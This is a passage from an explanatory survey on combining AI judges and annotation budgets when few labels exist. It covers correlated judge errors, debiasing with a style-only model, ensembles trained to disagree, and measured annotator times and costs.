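| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

On MNLI, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for effective votes, nine judges counted for about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). Errors were nearly as correlated between judges from different families as between judges from the same family. Asking for reasoning before the verdict raised the correlation to 0.46. More elaborate ways of combining votes hardly helped. Those that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with the correct labels available to set the weights.

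Kohli emphasises that the best single judge matched or beat the panel, but identifying that judge requires labels. With 20 labels, the standard error of a judge's measured accuracy is about 10 points, too large to separate the nine judges on MNLI, whose accuracies run from 64% to 72%. The panel's accuracy was 72.0% and the judges' average was 67.5%, so using the panel is better than choosing a judge at random. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel beat each of its members at labelling product data, even though its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt for the same model added little.

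Very large panels are not much better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared panels with the full spread of people's labels, such as 60% for one label and 40% for another. On three inference tasks, the average of 32 judges came as close to that spread as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people would. On toxic comments, the average was only as close as a sample of about 1.5 people. Extrapolating from the three inference tasks gives a ceiling of 2.4 to 4.0 people, even with an unlimited number of similar judges.

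All of these judges gave written verdicts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether probes on different models' activations would make more independent errors, using true and false statements and 15 open models. Two judges both accepted 13.3% of the false statements with written verdicts and 9.1% with probes. This improvement came from better accuracy, as the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts (0.28 against 0.25).

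The same study gives a formula that helps explain why choosing judges from different families achieves so little. If two judges wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the bad answers, and these errors have correlation ρ, both accept a share

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two of the teacher's judges each approve 20% of callous answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within families for one kind of probe, both judges approve 9.8% of those answers. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, the average across families, reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each judge's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In the study's data, however, pairing different families made no consistent difference to shared errors. With one kind of probe, two probes from different families both accepted false statements slightly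 less often than two from the same family (8.9% against 9.8%). With another kind, they did so slightly more often (8.9% against 8.4%).

Gorbett and colleagues also show how to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both judges a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both statements, they must share an error. The teacher's counterfactual edits allow the same check for the sentence rule. The check misses shared errors when the judges get both versions wrong.

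### Adding a judge that knows only style

Instead of hoping that judges have different shortcuts, the teacher can give the shortcut to one judge on purpose. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a small model that can use only the suspect features. They then freeze it and train the main model as its partner. The two models' probabilities are multiplied for each label and rescaled to add up to 1:

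combined probability ∝ main model's probability × style model's probability.

Training adjusts the main model so that the combined prediction fits the labels. The style model already accounts for whatever style can predict, so learning it again in the main model would not improve the fit. After training, the researchers discard the style model and use only the main one.

In the teacher's 20 answers, a style model based only on whether the prose is plain would give plain answers an 8/11 (73%) chance of approval and heavy ones 2/9 (22%). If the main model gives a callous answer in plain prose a 40% chance of approval, multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.40 × 0.73 = 0.29 for approval and 0.60 × 0.27 = 0.16 for rejection, so the combined chance of approval is 64%. The main model already favoured rejection, but the combination wrongly favours approval. To correct this, the main model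 has to lower its own figure below 27%, and it can't use the plain prose to do so.

The effect on the whole training set is easy to calculate. With the usual loss, each answer pushes the main model's score up or down by the difference between the label and the predicted probability. At the start, when the main model gives every answer 50%, the pushes are:

| Answers | Number | Push from each, main model alone | Push from each, with the style model |
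|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, approved | 8 | +0.50 | +0.27 |
| Plain, rejected | 3 | −0.50 | −0.73 |
| Heavy, approved | 2 | +0.50 | +0.78 |
| Heavy, rejected | 7 | −0.50 | −0.22 |

For a model trained alone, the pushes on the 11 plain answers add up to +2.5, so it learns to approve plain prose. Adding the style model brings this sum to zero, along with the sum for the nine heavy answers. The pushes on the ten considerate answers still add up to +3.7 and those on the ten callous answers to −3.7, so the main model can learn from content.

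Clark and colleagues tested the method on several tasks. For inference, the style model used the word overlap between the two sentences, and the hard test contained pairs for which overlap is misleading. For questions about a passage, the style model searched for the sentence most similar to the question, and the hard test added a distracting sentence that resembled the question. The last column shows a variant in which the main model also learns how much weight to give the style model on each text.

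| Test | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Multiplying probabilities | Adjustable trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, hard | 62.4 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 66.2 |
| Inference, ordinary | 84.2 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Questions, hard | 42.5 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| Questions, ordinary | 80.6 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 75.9 |

The gains on the hard tests are substantial, but the method that gained most on hard questions lost nearly five points on ordinary ones. A simpler method, which gives more weight to examples the style model got wrong, did best on hard inference with BERT but failed on questions. The adjustable version also needs a penalty to keep training from cancelling the style model's influence. Clark and colleagues had no suitable validation set, so they chose the strength of that penalty on the hard test itself, which probably inflates the results in the last column.

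Multiplying the models' probabilities can overcorrect. In an artificial version of the inference task, a planted word usually indicated the label, and a second word marked the texts where it was unreliable. On those texts, the main model learned to give the indicated label too low a probability, 22.5% instead of the 33% an unbiased model would have given. Letting the main model adjust how much the other model's probabilities counted fixed this.

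With 20 labels, the main difficulty is that there are few exceptions. The teacher's two heavily weighted approved answers supply 42% of the upward push, compared with 20% in ordinary training, so any quirk they share could easily become the next shortcut. If she trains a probe, long training can also cancel the style model's contribution, as it cancels reweighting.

The style model also has to stay simple. It can combine sentence length, jargon and perplexity, so she doesn't have to balance the examples across every combination of them. But if she gives it 20 features, it may fit all 20 verdicts and leave the main model almost nothing to learn.

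### Training judges to disagree

Diversity-seeking ensembles are meant to find the shortcut without the teacher having to name it, as she must for biased-member ensembles. Lee, Yao and Finn proposed a two-step version in *Diversify and Disambiguate* in 2022. They first train several classifiers that all fit the labelled examples, and penalise them for making related predictions on a separate set of unlabelled examples. They then use a few extra labels to choose which classifier to keep.

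Teney and colleagues, in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, pursue the same aim without the unlabelled examples. They train a set of models together and penalise any two whose outputs respond to the same changes in the input. Once one model has learned the easiest rule, the others have to find different ones. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez did something similar with handwritten digits, training a second network to avoid whatever the first had relied on. The experiments in both newer papers used mainly images.

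The selection step uses labels efficiently because the teacher needs to read only the answers on which the judges disagree. Suppose two judges remain, one following her standard and the other the sentence rule. Whenever one is right on a disputed answer, the other is wrong. If the better judge is right on 90% of these answers, the selection step picks it 90% of the time with one label and 97% of the time with three. If it is right on only 70%, the step picks it 84% of the time with five labels and 92% of the time with 11.

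Finding a judge worth selecting is harder, because the penalty favors any difference between judges and many different rules fit 20 labels. One judge might give higher scores to answers that mention a family, and another to answers that open with "I". The better of the two could still be a bad judge, so the teacher also has to test the one she chooses on fresh answers.

The result also depends on the unlabelled answers. If plain prose and careful argument always went together in them, a judge of prose and a judge of content would make identical predictions, and the penalty would push at least one of them towards something else. Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information, which is about 0.13 in natural units between the sentence rule and her own verdicts on her 20 answers, so even that correlation would make the penalty count somewhat against the pair of judges she hopes to find. Answers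 from another school, or heavy rewrites of plain answers, would separate the two rules better.

Choosing existing judges for their diversity is easier than training new ones. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced at most two. In all eight cases, at least one replacement raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of diversity by 25% to 56%. The models they added ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, and those they removed were among the top six. But they chose and tested the panels on the same items, about 1,000 for each task, and 20 labels are too few to detect a gain of one point.

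### Which design suits a judge with 20 labels?

| Design | What the teacher must know about the shortcut | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Nothing, but the judges must not share it | Several judges |
| Style-only member | What it is and how to measure it | A judge she can train, and enough exceptions to the shortcut |
| Training for disagreement | Nothing, if she can recognise the right judge afterwards | Unlabelled answers that break the link, and labels for some of them |

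Averaging is the most practical choice at this size. She can give her examples and a written statement of her standard to about three models from different companies, without training any of them. This should reduce random errors and self-preference, but she should deal with the sentence rule separately, in the examples themselves. If she uses a probe and suspects that plain prose is the shortcut, a style-only member of the ensemble is worth trying once she has found more considerate answers in heavy prose and callous ones in plain prose. Training for disagreement suits someone who has many unmarked answers, doesn't know what the shortcut is, and can train models.

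A panel can also help her decide which answers to label next. Answers the judges disagree on are likely to be informative, but judges that share a shortcut will tend to agree, so she should read some unanimous verdicts too. In Kohli's MNLI test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. At a 9.1% error rate, she would have a 94% chance of finding at least one mistake in 30 unanimous verdicts. She would learn most from callous answers in plain prose and considerate ones in heavy prose, because a shared preference for plain writing would lead the whole panel to the wrong verdict on both.

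## What does each method cost in annotators' time, and what does the time buy?

The ethics teacher has to read her students' answers whichever method she uses. After that, giving a verdict takes a moment, highlighting takes somewhat longer, and an edit requires her to write. Researchers have timed most of these tasks, mainly on film reviews and single sentences.

### Measured times and pay

In pilot studies for the 2019 experiments, Kaushik and colleagues found that crowd workers took about five minutes to edit a film review and four to edit an inference sentence. They paid $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check, with three checkers for each inference pair, and spent $10,778 in all. That is about 94 cents for each of the 11,504 edited texts they kept. (The stated prices add up to more than this, so workers may have received one payment for two short sentence edits.)

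Experts seem to be quicker. Gardner and colleagues' experts took one to three minutes per example for most of their contrast sets, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000, according to Huang and colleagues. Professional annotators were about as fast in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020), where they usually produced three inference examples in three to four minutes.

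Zaidan and colleagues timed four people labelling film reviews with and without highlighting the evidence. Labelling alone took between 28 seconds and 1.7 minutes per review. Highlighting 5 to 11 phrases as well multiplied the four people's times by 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5. The fastest labeller had the highest ratio, because any extra time is a larger multiple of a short labelling time. All four were quicker when they labelled and highlighted together than when they did each task separately, because a reader who has chosen a label has already found some of the evidence for it.

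In a larger study, *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022), 332 people labelled the same ten film reviews, which averaged 225 words. Highlighting the evidence for their label took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone, and highlighting the evidence for the opposite label as well took 3.8 times as long. The teacher might want the opposing evidence marked in answers that concede a point before overriding it. Participants received $10 for a median of 33 minutes, or about $18 an hour.

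They agreed almost perfectly on the labels but poorly on the highlights, with a Krippendorff's α of about 0.3 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A project that wants to know which words people in general count as evidence may therefore have to pay several annotators per text. The teacher doesn't have this problem, because she is teaching her own standard. Sullivan and colleagues also tried an interface that made people click each word instead of dragging across a phrase. It saved time, but the median participant marked about 5% of the words instead of about 12%. Carton and colleagues found that missing evidence does more harm than surplus evidence, so the time saved might not be worth the lost highlights.

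Marking every piece of evidence in a long document is much slower. Annotators hired for *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of models that give evidence for their answers, took 5 minutes for a film review, 21 for a Wikipedia passage and 31 for an article about a medical trial. The medical professionals who read the trials cost about $13 per article, or $25 an hour. The crowd workers who read the Wikipedia passages received $1.50 per passage, or $4.30 an hour. DeYoung and colleagues say this low rate was unintended, as they had not expected the job to take so long.

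| Job | Source | Year | Text | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a film review | Kaushik and colleagues | 2019 | Reviews, without the longest fifth | 5 |
| Edit an inference sentence | Kaushik and colleagues | 2019 | One sentence | 4 |
| Write a contrast example | Gardner and colleagues | 2020 | Varies by dataset | 1 to 3 |
| Write an inference sentence | Bowman and colleagues | 2020 | One sentence | 1 to 1.3 |
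| Label a film review | Zaidan and colleagues | 2007 | 774 tokens | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Label and highlight it | Zaidan and colleagues | 2007 | 774 tokens | 1.2 to 4.1 |
| Label and highlight a review | Sullivan and colleagues | 2022 | 225 words | 2.5 times a label |
| Label a short extract | Joshi and colleagues | 2022 | Part of a review | 2.3 |
| Highlight it, given the label | Joshi and colleagues | 2022 | Part of a review | 1.8 |
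| Label and highlight it | Joshi and colleagues | 2022 | Part of a review | 4.4 |
| Mark all evidence, film review | DeYoung and colleagues | 2019 | 774 tokens | 5 |
| Mark all evidence, Wikipedia | DeYoung and colleagues | 2019 | 800 to 1,500 tokens | 21 |
| Mark all evidence, medical trial | DeYoung and colleagues | 2019 | 4,761 tokens | 31 |

Times from different studies are hard to compare. In 2022, crowd workers took longer to label a short extract than Zaidan and colleagues' annotators took to label a whole review, perhaps because the crowd workers' times include reading instructions or taking breaks. Ratios of times within a single study are more reliable.

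### When is an edit cheaper than a new example?

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, treated the choice between edits and new examples as a budgeting problem. Crowd workers edited existing yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, adding or removing up to four terms to reverse the answer. This turned about 4,000 questions into 17,000.

Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edited one cost r, the cost ratio. If each original and its edits form a cluster of c questions, then C clusters cost

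b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C.

With a budget of 1,500 units and clusters of four, the formula gives:

| Cost ratio r | Cost of a cluster | Clusters | Questions in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2.0 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 535 | 2,140 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 375 | 1,500 |
| No edits | – | – | 1,500 |

Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on sets of this kind and tested it on questions edited by experts, questions from another dataset, and ordinary questions. When an edit cost as much as a new question, cluster size made no difference on two of the three tests. Edits gave better results for the same budget when they cost at most 0.6 times as much as new questions (r ≤ 0.6). At a ratio of 0.6, the paper reports gains of 9% on the expert edits and 4.5% on the other dataset, although one of its chart captions gives the gains as 3% to 5%. Some of the benefit may come from the edited questions being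 harder, since workers had to keep editing until a trained model was unsure of the answer.

The edited questions cost $0.20 each. The researchers did not know what the original questions had cost and guessed $0.60, which makes r one third. If a new question cost $0.33 or less, r would be above 0.6 and editing would have no advantage.

Bowman and colleagues measured both the time each method took and its benefits. They had 19 professional annotators build five sets of 8,500 inference examples each. In the ordinary method, annotators read a premise and wrote three hypotheses from scratch. In two of the alternatives, they instead edited a copy of the premise or a similar sentence. Editing was no faster, even though the annotators had more practice by the time they reached it. Using a whole paragraph as the premise instead of a single sentence didn't slow them down. Annotators probably spent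 most of their time deciding what to write, which they still have to do when editing.

These annotators were turning one sentence into another, not reversing the label of a finished example, so their timings are only a rough guide to counterfactual edits, but they suggest a time ratio near 1. The edited sets had a weaker link between negation and contradiction, yet none of the alternatives improved a model's results on eight other language tasks. Huang and colleagues cite these timings when they argue that crowdsourced edits, as then collected, had no obvious value for training.

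The teacher's ratio is even worse, because her students have already written their answers, whereas Khashabi and colleagues assume that somebody has to write each new question. To get a new example, she only has to read an answer and label it. If that takes one minute and an edit takes five, r is 5, and an edit would have to take 36 seconds to reach the 0.6 threshold. If she runs out of answers, writing a new one might take her 15 minutes, and a five-minute edit would then have a ratio of one third.

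### Labels, highlights or both for the same hours

Joshi and colleagues compared labels and highlights at equal cost. They began with 1,000 labelled extracts from film reviews and used the times in the table above to work out what more hours would buy. The extra time could go on labelling new extracts, on highlighting the original 1,000, or on labelling and highlighting new ones. The scores below are contrast consistency on edited film reviews, averaged over three training runs, with the number of extracts in brackets:

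| Extra time | Labels only | Highlights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| 10 minutes | 68.2 (4) | 73.8 (5) | 65.0 (2) |
| 30 minutes | 68.7 (13) | 72.2 (16) | 65.2 (7) |
| 5 hours | 71.6 (128) | 72.4 (163) | 74.5 (68) |
| 24 hours | 71.6 (615) | 73.4 (783) | 70.7 (328) |
| 48 hours | 77.1 (1,229) | 73.4 (at most 1,000) | 78.7 (657) |

They conclude that a small budget is better spent on highlights and a large one on new labels, with or without highlights. They say that on reviews from other sources, 30 minutes of highlighting did about as well as 24 hours of either alternative.

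The first half of that conclusion is doubtful. Adding four labelled extracts to 1,000 can hardly have lowered the model's score by almost four points, and five highlights can hardly have raised it by two. The standard deviation between runs was 6.8 points with no extra annotation and reached 16.9 in one of the small-budget conditions, so chance could explain every difference in the upper rows. On artificial test sentences, half an hour of labelling did better than 48 hours, which also looks like noise.

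Results in the 48-hour row vary less, with standard deviations of 1.5 points for labels alone and 1.1 for labels with highlights. There, training on 657 extracts with both worked at least as well as training on 1,229 with labels alone. This is the best evidence here that highlights can be worth the time they take, though it comes from one small model and a task where a list of opinion words had worked as well as human highlights. Highlights alone stopped helping, partly because there were only 1,000 extracts to highlight.

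The cancer study's results are less favourable to highlights. Metzner and colleagues call the gains "somewhat underwhelming" for the effort and recommend labelling more reports if the aim is accuracy. But they compared equal numbers of highlights and new reports, and a highlight may take much less time. Their specialists highlighted evidence while already reading the report to correct a program's suggested diagnosis. New reports raised one model's accuracy six times as much as highlights did, and the other's twice as much. If gains are proportional to the number of items, highlights would raise accuracy more per hour only if each took less than a sixth as long as a new report for the first model, or less than half as long for the second. Metzner and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that collecting the label and the highlight in one sitting is the best use of annotators' time.

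### The cost of checking machine-written edits

A language model can write edits for very little money. Rewriting a review twice for RATE cost about a quarter of a cent. The teacher's time goes on reading the results. If checking an edit takes t minutes and a share v of the edits really reverse her verdict, each usable edit costs her

t / v minutes.

In Wang and colleagues' study, people accepted 42% of one model's edits to film reviews. At that rate, if each check takes one minute, annotators need 2.4 minutes to get a usable edit, about half the five minutes needed to write one. Checking is faster than writing at these speeds as long as more than 20% of the edits are valid.

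But a proper check may take longer than labelling a text, because she has to compare two versions, decide whether the argument changed as intended, and make sure the prose didn't change with it. At two minutes per check, a usable edit takes 4.8 minutes, and the saving almost disappears. She can recover some of the lost time by keeping edits that didn't change her verdict as texts labelled with that verdict, although they don't balance their originals.

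### The cost of running a panel

Adding a judge to a panel takes none of the teacher's time, but she pays for every answer it scores. Suppose her prompt holds 20 labelled answers and one new one, each about 300 tokens long, and each model charges an assumed $2 per million tokens. One judge then processes 6,300 tokens per answer, which costs 1.3 cents. A panel of three costs 3.8 cents per answer, or $38 for 1,000 answers. Having the judges write out their reasoning would add to the cost.

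At the $25 an hour that the medical professionals earned, $38 buys about an hour and a half of expert time, or 90 one-minute labels. Ethics specialists may charge more or less. The labels are a one-time expense, whereas the panel costs money again for each new batch of answers. A panel of small models can save money if it replaces a more expensive judge, as Verga and colleagues' panel did.

### A ten-hour budget

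Suppose the teacher has ten hours. The table assumes that a label takes her one minute, which is within the range Zaidan and colleagues measured for longer texts, and that a one-sentence explanation takes another minute:

| What she produces | Minutes each | Number in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1 | 600 |
| Labels with a one-sentence explanation | 2 | 300 |
| Labels with highlights | 2 to 2.5 | 240 to 300 |
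| Labels with highlights for and against | 3.8 | 158 |
| Usable machine-written edits of labelled answers | 2.4 | about 250 |
| Her own edits of labelled answers | 5 | 120 |
| New answers, each labelled and edited by her | 6 | 100 pairs |

Labelling produces by far the most items for the annotators' time, but the count doesn't show how each item affects the shortcut. With 600 labels, chance correlations will have disappeared, but a correlation that comes from the students themselves will remain, so the sentence rule could still be right on about 450 of the 600.

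She could balance the labels by discarding some. One answer in ten is both heavy and approved, so the smallest of the four cells would hold about 60 answers, and cutting the other three to that size would leave 240. The same ten hours spent on pairs would give her 200 texts. The sentence rule does no better than guessing on the balanced set, or on the pairs if her edits leave the prose style unchanged. The balanced set has more kinds of argument because it contains 240 different answers instead of 100, but the pairs also balance style features she hasn't measured.

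She may run out of answers to label before she runs out of time. If her students have written only 60, labelling them all takes one hour, and in the other nine she can make 108 edits, nearly two for each answer. Khashabi and colleagues recommend edits in this situation because, on two of their three tests, edited questions were about as useful as the new ones they replaced.

The same ten hours also have to cover testing. A content test on 50 fresh answers, each labelled and edited by hand, would take five hours, and its results would still have a margin of error of up to 14 points. A style test takes less time if a model writes the edits, because reading 100 of them at a minute each takes an hour and 40 minutes.

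The differences in time are small for the 20 answers she started with. Labels take 20 minutes, highlights add 20 to 30, and editing every answer adds 100, so she could do all three in two and a half hours. The differences matter much more to a developer. At five minutes each, the 1,707 review edits in Kaushik and colleagues' training set come to 142 hours of writing, or about $3,600 at the medical professionals' rate.
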